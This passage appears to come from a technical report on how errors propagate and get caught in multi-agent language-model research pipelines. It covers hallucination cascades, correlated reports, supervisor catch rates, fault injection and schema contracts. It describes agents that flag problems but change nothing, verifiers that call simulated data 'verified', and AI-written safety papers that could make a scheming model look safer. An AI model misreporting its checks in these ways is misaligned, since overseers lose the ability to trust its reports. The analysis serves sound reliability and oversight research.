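Errors can also shrink as models rewrite each other's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested chains of two and three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first model answered a prompt. Each later model received the prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The main experiment had 500 runs, 250 with each chain length. The models didn't read or cite web pages, so the experiment measured whether claims were true, not whether sources supported them.

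The researchers scored each answer by splitting it into claims, measuring how similar each claim was in meaning to a list of reference facts, and asking a model judge whether the claim was sound. A formula combined the two results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The similarity measure may miss errors like Arden's, because "rose 12 percent" and "was expected to rise 12 percent" are so similar. Rasheed and colleagues point out that, in general, similarity shows whether two texts share a subject, but not whether one supports or contradicts the other.

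In the two-model chains, the average score fell from 0.413 for the first answer to 0.345 for the last. In the three-model chains, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so the final score was about 64 percent of the first. Jamshidi and colleagues call this ratio the amplification factor, and a value below 1 means errors shrank. However, factual accuracy in the three-model chains fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

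The researchers also matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next answer:

| What the next model did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a hallucinated claim | 35.2% |
| Preserved it | 21.3% |
| Weakened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Amplified a hallucinated claim | 7.3% |
| Distorted or needlessly removed a sound claim | 3.8% |
| Transformed a claim | 1.6% |

Corrections were much more common than amplifications, but some of the improvement came from deleting content. The table has no category for claims that build on earlier ones. A recommendation based on the 12 percent figure would be a new claim, and matching sentences by meaning might not connect it to the original.

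The fall in the score is hard to interpret because the models seem to have run in a fixed order. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for the first position to six decimal places, and Llama-3-70B's is identical to the score for the third, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went last in the three-model chains. Llama may simply write answers that score better under this system.

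A separate test of six model orders partly resolves this. Chains ending with Llama finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 at 0.326 and 0.338. But GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first, so seeing earlier answers seems to have helped it.

Jamshidi and colleagues also define two designs that are closer to a supervisor with workers. In the parallel design, several models answer separately, and a formula selects an answer that agrees with the others, giving more weight to models and answers with low hallucination scores. In the second design, a coordinator merges answers from specialists. The paper gives equations for both designs but no results, so the measured reduction applies only to chains. In the parallel design, agreement is a sign of reliability only if the models don't tend to make the same mistakes.

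### Two reports from one page

The supervisor in the bus example might ask a second worker to check the Arden figure. A similar search will probably return the same council document, and a similar model may mistake the forecast for a result. If so, the supervisor has two reports of a 12 percent rise. If it then writes that two independent investigations reached the same figure, it has strengthened the claim without any new evidence.

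Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a precise condition for a report that adds nothing. Let Θ be the unknown fact, in this case the actual change in ridership, let R be the reports already received, and let Z be a new report. Z adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

So for anyone who already has R, reading Z would not change the probability of any value of Θ. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network creates many identities.

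A second report on the same page may still add information, since the second worker could notice a detail the first missed. Bara calculates how much in a simple case, where the reports are equally reliable, their errors are normally distributed and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Then *m* reports are worth *m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent ones. If ρ is 0.7, three reports are worth 1.25 independent reports, and adding more can't raise the total above about 1.43.

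Bara also made more than 20,000 calls to a language model on invented documents. A statistical formula combined the resulting reports as if they were independent and gave a range for the true value. The range contained the true value 94 percent of the time with one report, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because it had become far too narrow. The problem went away when the reports came from more documents. Comparing the wording of reports was a poor way to detect shared sources. When a program grouped similar reports, its results depended heavily on how the reports were written and hardly at all on how many documents they were based on.

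The formula assumed independence by design, so this experiment doesn't show that a language model would make the same mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models directly, using claims about invented people. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three, even when they were told in a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take account of information about where the reports came from, but the experimenters supplied that information. An integrator often has only the reports and their links, and two different links can lead to copies of one press release.

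Even a model that recognizes a shared source may not adjust for it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several papers from the same clinical trial. However, recognizing the connection and weighing the evidence were separate tasks.

Using different models for different workers only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer, on average, 42 percent of the time in one dataset and 60 percent in another, about twice the baseline rates or more. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though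 at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Both studies used questions with set answers. Research workers write free-form text, so they are less likely to agree on exactly the same wrong figure by chance, but a shared source makes such agreement much more likely.

An integrator that uses the same model as its workers may find their misreadings plausible and accept them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted another system's mistake more often when it matched a wrong answer they already considered plausible.

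*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses this problem in AI safety research. Several papers written by AI agents might together suggest that a new model is unlikely to be scheming (hiding goals of its own). If the agents share training data or the papers share an assumption, treating the papers as independent makes the model look safer than the evidence warrants. This can happen even when each paper is correct by itself.

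Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a reviewer model often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it can confirm that a report is consistent and still miss an error that entered earlier. In the bus example, a reviewer with only the two worker reports would find that both give 12 percent.

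## How often do supervisors catch worker errors?

The supervisor is usually the first reader of a worker report, and many designs rely on it to notice when a report is wrong. Two rates describe how well it does this. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong or unsupported claims that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound claims that it flags. The catch rate means little on its own, since a supervisor that flagged every claim would catch every error.

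A literature search found no direct measurement of either rate for a supervisor that sees only worker reports. Most available studies measure related outcomes, such as whether the final answer was right or whether a model can find the faulty step afterwards when given the complete log.

### What a catch rate is worth

Suppose *n* workers each return one report, and each report contains an error with probability *p*, independently of the others. The supervisor misses an error with probability 1 − *d*. A worker therefore adds an undetected error to the result with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the chance that no worker does so is

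(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

With five workers and *p* = 0.10, the result is free of worker errors 59 percent of the time if the supervisor catches nothing, 77 percent if it catches half of the errors and 95 percent if it catches nine in ten. In larger jobs, the supervisor must catch a larger share of errors to reach the same percentage. The formula also works for individual claims. The last row of the table shows this for five reports of ten claims each, with 2 percent of claims wrong.

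| Job | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reports, *p* = 0.10 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 reports, *p* = 0.10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 claims, *p* = 0.02 | 36% | 61% | 90% |

These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that the supervisor fixes every error it flags. If it fixes only a share *r* of the errors it flags, *d* should be replaced with *dr*. With five workers, a supervisor that flags 90 percent of errors but fixes only half of those gets an error-free result 75 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. The formula also assumes that workers make errors independently. When they share mistakes, errors are concentrated in fewer runs, but the supervisor has fewer disagreements to notice.

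The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can outnumber correct flags when most reports are sound. Of 100 reports with *p* = 0.10, 10 are wrong and 90 are sound. A supervisor with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.10 flags 5 of the wrong reports and 9 of the sound ones, so almost two-thirds of its flags are false alarms.

### What a supervisor can check without the sources

A supervisor that has only the reports can still check them in several ways. It can notice that two reports disagree, that a worker's subtotals don't add up to its total, or that the Brill worker never answered the question about Brill. It can also compare a claim with what the model learned in training, so a misplaced decimal point in a large company's revenue may stand out. In the bus example, a 12 percent rise in ridership is ordinary, so it would not look suspicious the way a 400 percent rise would.

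These tests check consistency and plausibility, which don't establish that the source supports the claim. Page 14 of the council document could contain a count of passengers in one version of the Arden run and a forecast in another. In both versions, the worker writes "ridership rose 12 percent in the first year" and links to the document. The supervisor receives the same text each time, so it is as likely to flag the supported claim as the unsupported one. For this pair, *d* equals *f* however capable the supervisor is, and telling it to be more suspicious would raise both rates together.

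The argument extends to reports that aren't identical. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the supervisor flags a claim when it reads the text *x*. Then

d − f = Σ [P(x | unsupported) − P(x | sound)] · q(x),

where the sum runs over all the texts a worker might write. The largest value this can take is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which runs from 0 when unsupported and sound claims read exactly alike to 1 when no text could come from both. A stronger supervisor can get closer to that ceiling but can't exceed it. Hedges and page numbers can raise the ceiling if workers use them honestly, because a claim that lacks them then looks different from one that has them.

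Models differ in how visible their mistakes are. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that Gemini-2.0-flash-lite mostly failed by giving incomplete answers, while GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete, confident answers with wrong facts. A supervisor can spot a missing answer by reading the report, but may not be able to tell that a complete answer contains a wrong name. *MAESTRO* also notes that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

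Supervisors may also respond to cues unrelated to whether evidence supports a worker's report. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that the model identity displayed for a worker can affect how much a supervisor trusts that worker.

### 17.2, 4.4 and 22.7 percent

The most widely quoted figures on supervision come from Kim and colleagues, who compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. They tested these five architectures with nine models on six benchmarks, which covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office tasks, software engineering and command-line work. This gave 260 configurations instead of 270 because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 before the last two benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

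The paper's introduction reports that independent systems amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralized systems, which have a supervisor, amplify them 4.4 times. These are trace-level factors, which Kim and colleagues define as a measure of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause. They estimated the factors from the tokens in the logs and did not count wrong claims, so the figures don't show that a supervisor stops about three-quarters of worker errors. The factors also couldn't be ratios of failed tasks. A single agent failed 53.4 percent of the time, so even a system that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

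The paper also defines a task-level factor, the failure rate of a multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent, and reports values of about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the pooled failure rates gives somewhat lower ratios, shown in the last column of the table.

| Architecture | Trace-level factor | Pooled success | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
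| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

The decentralized design has the second-worst trace-level factor and the best success rate. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of performance, the trace-level factor had no significant main effect (*p* = 0.658) and no significant interaction with the number of tools. Its interaction with single-agent performance was significant (*p* = 0.022), but not after correction for multiple tests. They concluded that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between architectures better than error propagation does. That conclusion is also hard to establish, because the model used one fixed value of each coordination measure for each architecture, so it can't easily separate the effect of one measure from the other differences between the designs.

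The independent design's aggregator was also not allowed to compare the workers' outputs, which a typical integrator can do. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 therefore can't show how much a supervisor adds over an integrator that reads the reports side by side.

The paper also claims that the centralized, hybrid and decentralized designs reduced errors by 22.7 percent on average, with a confidence interval from 20.1 to 25.3 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled results, in which a supervised system succeeded 46.3 percent of the time and a single agent 46.6 percent. If supervision had turned 22.7 percent of the single agent's failures into successes, the success rate would have risen to about 59 percent. Both results could be right if the 22.7 percent refers to factual errors within a run, since a run with fewer wrong statements can still fail its task. It is difficult to tell which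 meaning is intended, because the paper uses the same symbol for the factual error rate and the share of failed tasks. Under either reading, the figure is not a catch rate, because it compares different runs rather than measuring the share of errors reaching a supervisor that the supervisor flagged.

The pooled averages also combine very different results across tasks. With a supervisor, success in financial analysis rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, while success in Minecraft planning fell from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to work that divides naturally into parallel parts and the drop to splitting up steps that have to happen in order. Both explanations are more about how the work was divided than about checking. On web browsing, the benchmark closest to research, a supervised system did almost exactly as well as a single agent, and the independent design did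 35 percent worse.

The breakdown by type of error is more useful here. Contradictions appeared in 12.3 to 18.7 percent of cases at baseline and in 9.1 percent with a supervisor. Failures to use information established earlier fell from 15.8–25.2 percent to 8.3 percent. Calculation errors that built up over several steps fell less, from at least 20.9 percent to 18.3 percent. This pattern fits the argument about consistency, because a supervisor can often notice a contradiction or an omission just by reading the reports. The paper's only other category is coordination failures, so it doesn't separately count claims that a source doesn't support.

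One side experiment suggests that better workers may help more than a better supervisor. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on the web browsing benchmark. In all three model families, centralized systems with strong workers did better than those with a strong supervisor. In the survival formula, halving *p* has the same effect as raising *d* from 0 to 0.5. But the experiment didn't measure *p* or *d*, and a supervisor also plans and writes, so its checking may have had little to do with the result.

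### Checks that pass the wrong answer

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to classify failures in seven popular multi-agent systems. Three categories in their taxonomy, MAST, concern verification: stopping too early (6.2 percent of failures), missing or incomplete verification (8.2 percent), and incorrect verification (9.1 percent).

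The last figure, 9.1 percent, is a share of all the failures that the annotators labeled, including those unrelated to checking. It is not a miss rate, which would require a count of every error the verifiers encountered, including the ones they caught.

Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers checked something easy. In one example, a system's chess program passed review because the code compiled, although the program didn't follow the rules of chess. When they added a check against the high-level goal of the task, task success improved by 15.6 percent. A programming verifier can make such a check with what it already has, because the request states the goal and the verifier can run the program. A supervisor checking the Arden figure would also need the council document.

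*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification occurred in 66 percent of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones. The corresponding figures were 83 and 43 percent for Kimi-K2, and 94 and 50 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* treats verification failures as a strong predictor of task failure, but they may not cause it, since a hard task could lead to both a bad check and a bad answer. A bad check also doesn't always ruin the result, since half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained one.

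*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two relevant failures. In the first, a missed error, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In the second, which is close to a false alarm, agents criticized each other's views and dropped a correct minority opinion under pressure to agree. A supervisor that compares reports could similarly reject the report of the one worker that found the right document.

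### Flags that changed nothing

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing what supervisors catch during a run. It examines 95 failed runs from two public collections, including 29 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, and 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of expert agents. A Claude model read each complete log, identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, and recorded whether anyone had flagged a problem and what happened next.

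In 29 of the 95 runs (31 percent), an agent or tool flagged a deviation. The agent at fault or its orchestrator did so in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. The share was higher for Magentic-One, at 41 percent, because its orchestrator keeps a progress record and detects loops. When it found a loop, it typically wrote a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

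No response in the 95 runs fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a taxonomy of failures between agents with private contexts, calls this "detection without consequence." In the formula, *r*, the share of flagged errors that the agents fixed, was zero.

We can infer little about supervisors in general from that zero or the 31 percent, because the sample contains only failed runs. If a supervisor catches an error and fixes it, the run may succeed and never enter the sample. Suppose 100 runs each contain one serious error, and the supervisor flags 80 of the errors and fixes 72. The other 28 runs fail, including 8 in which the supervisor flagged the error. In a study of only the failed runs, the catch rate would be 29 percent, although the supervisor caught 80 percent of all the errors.

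Selection doesn't explain how agents handled evidence that was already in the logs. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. A supervisor with access to the sources may therefore still miss errors unless something makes it compare the sources with the claims.

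The study has other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues have not yet compared the Claude model's records with human annotations under the same protocol. In the 88 runs that already had a human label for the decisive mistake, the model placed the error's origin within one step of that label 59 percent of the time, though the origin and the decisive mistake are defined slightly differently. More than half of the Magentic-One runs also ended abnormally, when the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding software issued an answer that no agent had written. In those runs, the supervisor had no further chance to correct errors.

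*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also lists "filing on unchecked corroboration," in which an agent submits a result because another agent seems to confirm it. Its comparison with MAST describes this problem as sharper when agents keep separate contexts, as a supervisor and its workers do.

### Finding the faulty step afterwards

Some studies give a model the complete record of a run and ask where the run went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps each, from seven agent systems. The final answer was wrong in 443 of them. Human annotators marked the first step whose correction would have led to the right answer, and 13 models then tried to find that step.

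The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right step 41.1 percent of the time, compared with 32.7 percent for GPT-5 and 8.7 percent for random guessing. Tool-use mistakes were the hardest to locate, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6 percent on them. Longer runs were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3 percent on runs of up to five steps to 23.9 percent on runs of eleven or more. The task isn't easy for people either. Annotators initially agreed on the step 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.9 percent on whether the run contained a hallucination.

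These scores come from deliberately difficult cases. Liu and colleagues first had four models judge each run, then removed the runs on which all four agreed. This took out the obvious errors, along with any that fooled all four models in the same way, so the remaining runs can't represent the mix of errors a supervisor would meet.

Locating the cause of an error is also a different task from catching the error during the run. The models in *AgentHallu* could read every step, including what the tools returned, after the run had finished. A supervisor usually has to decide whether anything is wrong from a short report, before the final answer exists. But it can reject a report without knowing which step caused the problem. If the Corley worker's figures contradict each other, the supervisor can send the report back without knowing which page the worker misread. A localization score of 41.1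 percent therefore neither estimates *d* nor sets a limit on it.

The same caution applies to the automatic annotator in MAST. It found 77 percent of the failures that people had marked, and 83 percent of the failures it reported were correct, but it worked from complete logs after the event. The 83 percent figure also isn't enough to calculate the false-alarm rate, *f*, which depends on how many sound items the annotator examined.

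### Planting errors on purpose

An experimenter who inserts the errors knows which claims are wrong and can count the ones a supervisor flags. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced one such tool for inserting errors, AutoInject, which alters one agent's messages before the others read them. By default, it alters every message from the faulty agent and puts semantic errors in 20 percent of the lines or sentences. Experimenters can vary both proportions to test how a team performs as one agent gets worse.

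*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses subtler changes. A model makes a minimal, fluent edit to an agent's text, such as changing a name, date or quantity, and leaves unrelated content alone. The altered report still reads naturally, so it imitates an ordinary worker error well. A separate judge then compares the final answer with a reference answer.

However, the final answer's score doesn't show whether the supervisor noticed the error. The judge's instructions count an abstention as incorrect, so a supervisor that noticed the altered figure and declined to answer would receive the same score as one that repeated it. A supervisor could also reach the right answer without noticing the error, perhaps because another worker supplied the correct figure or the altered sentence didn't affect the answer. To measure *d*, the experimenter has to record whether the supervisor flagged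 the claim, separately from whether the answer was right.

Flags can also be recorded incorrectly. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment that planted three errors in a team of travel-planning agents. The booking agent had the wrong destination and airport code, the advisor had weather for the wrong month, and the planner had only part of the trip in its structured notes. An automatic judge counted agents' reports of their teammates' errors as hallucinations. An agent that warns "the booking agent has the wrong city" has to mention the wrong city. A judge that looks only for contradictions with the reference facts can mistake that warning for the error, so a supervisor that caught more errors could appear to make more.

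In other experiments, the error enters before the worker writes its report. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) intercepts an agent's first tool call and changes one important value, for example by replacing London with Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The agent can detect the change only from the result, which describes the wrong city or date. A worker in this position is more likely than its supervisor to catch the error, because the worker knows what it asked for and can read the full result. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also injects faults, but to compare ways of recovering from them.

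The table compares the nearest available evidence. Two of the studies, Yang and colleagues' detector for coding reports and the *RUIBench* test of robot-controlling agents, come from outside multi-agent research. In both, a model checked another agent's claims against evidence.

| Who checked | What the checker could see | Type of error | *d* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in a research pipeline | Worker reports and links | Unsupported claims | None found | None found |
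| Agents in tests with altered messages (AutoInject, *From Local Errors to System Failures*) | Messages from other agents | Planted errors | None found | None found |
| Tool-using agent (*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*) | Results of the altered tool call | Planted wrong city, date or similar value | None found | None found |
| Agents and tools in failed runs (Wang and colleagues) | Their own inputs during the run | Natural errors of many kinds | Unknown; flags in 31% of failed runs | None found |
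| Automatic annotator (Cemri and colleagues) | Complete log, afterwards | Failures in the MAST taxonomy | 77% | Unknown; 83% of flags correct |
| Fresh model (*RUIBench*) | Final images from the task | False claims of completion | 70.2% and 80.9%, for two agents | None found |
| GPT-6 Astra with a one-line request (Yang and colleagues) | Coding report and work record | Unfaithful claims | 59.7% | 4.2% |
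| FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra (Yang and colleagues) | Coding report and work record | Unfaithful claims | 87.0% | 2.2% |

Every numerical catch rate in the table comes from a checker that had the log, the images or the work record, so using 0.87 in the survival formula would be wrong for a supervisor that reads only summaries. The last two rows show that the checking procedure matters too, since the same model did much better with FaithDetector's procedure than with a one-line request.

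The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to set up. Researchers could take worker reports whose claims people have already checked against the sources, then replace some of those sources with versions that no longer support the claim, such as one that gives a forecast where the original gave a count. Because the reports wouldn't change, a supervisor without the sources would flag sound and unsupported claims at the same rate. Any improvement after it received the sources would show how much reading them helped. A second set of reports, written by workers that had actually misread their sources, would show how often such mistakes leave signs in the wording.

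## What can a typed output contract catch?

A supervisor without the sources can't tell whether a number in a worker's report is a count or a forecast, but a typed output contract can require the worker to include the exact passage it relied on. Code checks each record against the contract and rejects any that violate it before the supervisor reads them.

### Schemas, validation and retries

The core of a contract is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields in a record. It lists each field's name and type (such as text, number or date), marks which fields are required, and can restrict a field to a fixed list of values. Developers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read.

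A developer can enforce a schema while the model is still writing. Before the model picks each token, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule as

p′(xₜ | earlier tokens) ∝ p(xₜ | earlier tokens) · 1[xₜ is valid],

where the last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. If a field allows only "stated," "calculated" or "inferred," the model can't write "probably."

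After the model has finished, ordinary code validates the record against the schema. It can also apply further rules, such as rejecting retrieval dates in the future. If the record fails, the code can send the model the error message and ask for a corrected version, up to a set number of retries.

Retries don't always produce a valid record. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) compared six Python implementations with and without retries in a small test of 25 tasks each. Three produced only valid records on the first call. For the other three, retries raised the average number of calls from 1 to between 1.6 and 2.2, but the share of valid records stayed at 80 percent for two and 60 percent for the third.

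### A contract for a research worker

The contract below would suit the workers in the bus example. Each record holds one claim.

| Field | Required form | What code can check | What needs a judgement of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | "Found," "not found" or "search failed" | The value is on the list and fits the other fields | Whether the search was wide enough to support "not found" |
| Claim | One sentence | The field has text and stays under a length limit | Whether the passage supports it |
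| Source address | A web address | The page loads, and the worker's log shows that the worker opened it | Whether this is a suitable source |
| Supporting passage | An exact copy | The same words occur in the source | Whether the worker left out a passage that says otherwise |
| Location | A page number or heading | The passage occurs there | Whether the surrounding text changes its meaning |
| Retrieval date | A calendar date | The date is real and matches the log | Whether the source is too old for the question |
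| Basis | "Stated," "calculated," "inferred" or "not applicable" | A calculated figure comes with a formula that produces it | Whether the source really states the claim |
| Unresolved doubts | A list of sentences, or "none" | The field has an entry | Whether the worker left out a doubt |

Several checks in the third column can't be done with the schema alone, because they need the worker's log or a copy of the page. The supervisor usually has neither, but the software that runs the worker can keep both.

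The result field determines what some of the other fields must contain. If the result is "found," the record must contain a passage. If it is "not found," the passage stays empty and the worker must list its searches. "Search failed" covers a timeout or an error message, so that a worker doesn't have to report a failed search as "not found."

The basis field takes the place of the confidence score used in many designs. Chen and Bibi (2026), in *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)*, describe a small company's system in which a research agent passes records to an agent that drafts sales proposals. The research record includes the client's annual revenue, with a source and a confidence value. Chen and Bibi call such schemas "contracts between agents" and claim that the schemas guarantee complete, correctly typed fields. The schema can't guarantee more than that, because a guessed revenue marked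 as highly confident would also pass. Chen and Bibi did not measure how many errors the schema caught. A basis is easier to check than a confidence score because a reader can compare a value marked "stated" with the passage.

The rule of one claim per record has some experimental support. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a language model build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, 61 of them retracted. For each addition, the model had to list the sets of source statements that would each be enough to support it. Choudhary calls these lists receipts, and tested them by removing some of the sources and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the rest.

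When a whole summary had a single receipt, predictions based on that receipt were correct only 33.3 percent of the time after the retracted papers were deleted, and 36.4 percent of the time after a different deletion. With one receipt per sentence, the figures were 100 and 87.6 percent. In nearly all the single-receipt errors, a summary was kept after it had lost its support. When one receipt covers a whole paragraph, a single well-supported sentence can make the others pass as supported.

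The first pair of figures covers only 7 and 25 summaries, minus a few undecided cases, though ten more random deletions showed errors in the same direction. The test also measures whether the model would write the sentence again, which it might do from memory even if no remaining source supported it. The model's sentences also shrank from an average of 16 words to 7, so part of the improvement came from making simpler claims.

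### Three records

Suppose the three workers return these records. In this version of the example, passenger counters later showed that Arden's ridership had risen by only 4 percent.

| Field | Brill | Corley | Arden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Found | Found | Found |
| Claim | Ridership in Brill rose 4 percent. | Ridership in Corley rose 11 percent in the first year. | Ridership in Arden rose 12 percent in the first year. |
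| Source address | "Council website" | Link to the annual bus report | Link to the council transport plan |
| Supporting passage | Missing | "Counters recorded 2,000,000 boardings in the year before the change and 2,220,000 in the year after." | "Excluding school buses, we expect ridership to rise by roughly 12 percent in the first year." |
| Location | Missing | Page 6 | Page 14 |
| Retrieval date | "Last week" | 2 October 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
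| Basis | "Reported" | Calculated: 2,220,000 / 2,000,000 − 1 | Stated |
| Unresolved doubts | Missing | "The count may include school buses." | None |
| Outcome | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |

The Brill record fails six checks. The code can list all six failures in one error message, and the worker can probably correct the record if it still has the page in its context. The checks don't test whether ridership in Brill rose 4 percent, and it may well have.

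The Corley record passes, and code can run the formula to confirm the 11 percent. The Arden record also passes, since its address works, its date is real, "stated" is an allowed value, and a text search finds the passage on page 14. But its claim is false, its basis is wrong, and the worker omitted the exclusion of school buses.

Even so, the Arden record, unlike the free-text report, shows the supervisor the word "expect" directly below the word "rose." A source that contained a count would have produced a different record, so a supervisor can in principle flag the unsupported claim more often than the sound one. It may still overlook the mismatch, as agents often overlooked contrary evidence in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

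The passage also reduces how much a later source check has to read. If a checker receives 50 claims with only links, it has to read 50 pages, or 250,000 tokens at 5,000 tokens a page. If it receives each claim with its passage, at 80 tokens a pair, it reads 4,000 tokens. Before that, ordinary code can search each page for the passage without a language model. The search has to ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, and it won't work on a scanned page until software has converted the image to text. It catches invented quotations, but catching real ones that don't support the claim requires a separate test of meaning.

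### Valid records with wrong contents

In their main study, Shapiro and colleagues measured how often valid records contained errors. They gave GPT-4o-mini 300 business tasks of five kinds, running each task three times through each of the six Python implementations, for a total of 5,400 runs. Code checked every record against its schema and then separately scored its contents, for instance by comparing extracted fields with the source document or by running a database query and comparing the results.

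Overall, 68.4 percent of the records were valid. The next table covers only the valid records and counts a record as flagged if its content score was below 0.99 out of 1.

| Task | Valid records | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing a support request | 551 | 175 | 32% |
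| Writing a database query | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarizing a report | 737 | 9 | 1% |
| All tasks | 3,691 | 1,290 | 35% |

The policy task is the closest to research, since its schema included an answer, quoted citations, a confidence value and a list of unsupported claims. It also had the highest share of flagged records. In the Arden record, the quotation appears in the source but doesn't establish the answer, a type of failure that Shapiro and colleagues describe.

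A flag suggests an error but does not confirm one. The 0.99 threshold is strict, nobody had reviewed the flagged records by hand, and the average content score for the two best implementations was above 0.92 on both of the most-flagged tasks. Most flagged records were therefore probably only partly wrong. But a single wrong field can matter a great deal if it contains the figure the supervisor needs.

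The comparison between implementations is less reliable. Three of them produced valid records almost every time, while the other three did so in 33 to 39 percent of runs. One of those weaker three used the model provider's own software kit with no extra framework. Its records were valid 38.8 percent of the time in this comparison but 100 percent of the time in the small retry test. Shapiro and colleagues don't explain the difference.

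Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, studied a different part of the worker's job, calling tools. They gave a small open-weight model eight software troubleshooting tasks. The model received its tool instructions as plain prose, as schemas, or as schemas with detailed error messages after each invalid call. All three versions contained the same information. The pilot had 276 scored runs, with limits of 3 to 12 steps.

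| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's input rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that were no use for the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by almost a third, but useless calls more than tripled. Part of that rise comes from how the pilot counted errors, since only valid calls could count as useless. The three kinds of bad call totaled 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, though some calls may have been counted twice. The model seems to have made about as many bad calls as before, with more of them in the correct form. The model had only half a billion parameters and never completed a task, so the pilot can't show whether schemas would help a capable worker finish more of its work.

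The third study found a clear benefit, though for a different kind of contract. In *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SWIFT, a system in which a language model designs a workflow of several model calls for a new task. The model's prompt includes "output contracts," which are rules for how each step should format its answer for the next one. SWIFT derives these rules from earlier workflows that did much of the work correctly but lost points for formatting. For example, a step might return "The answer is 42" to a program that accepts only "42."

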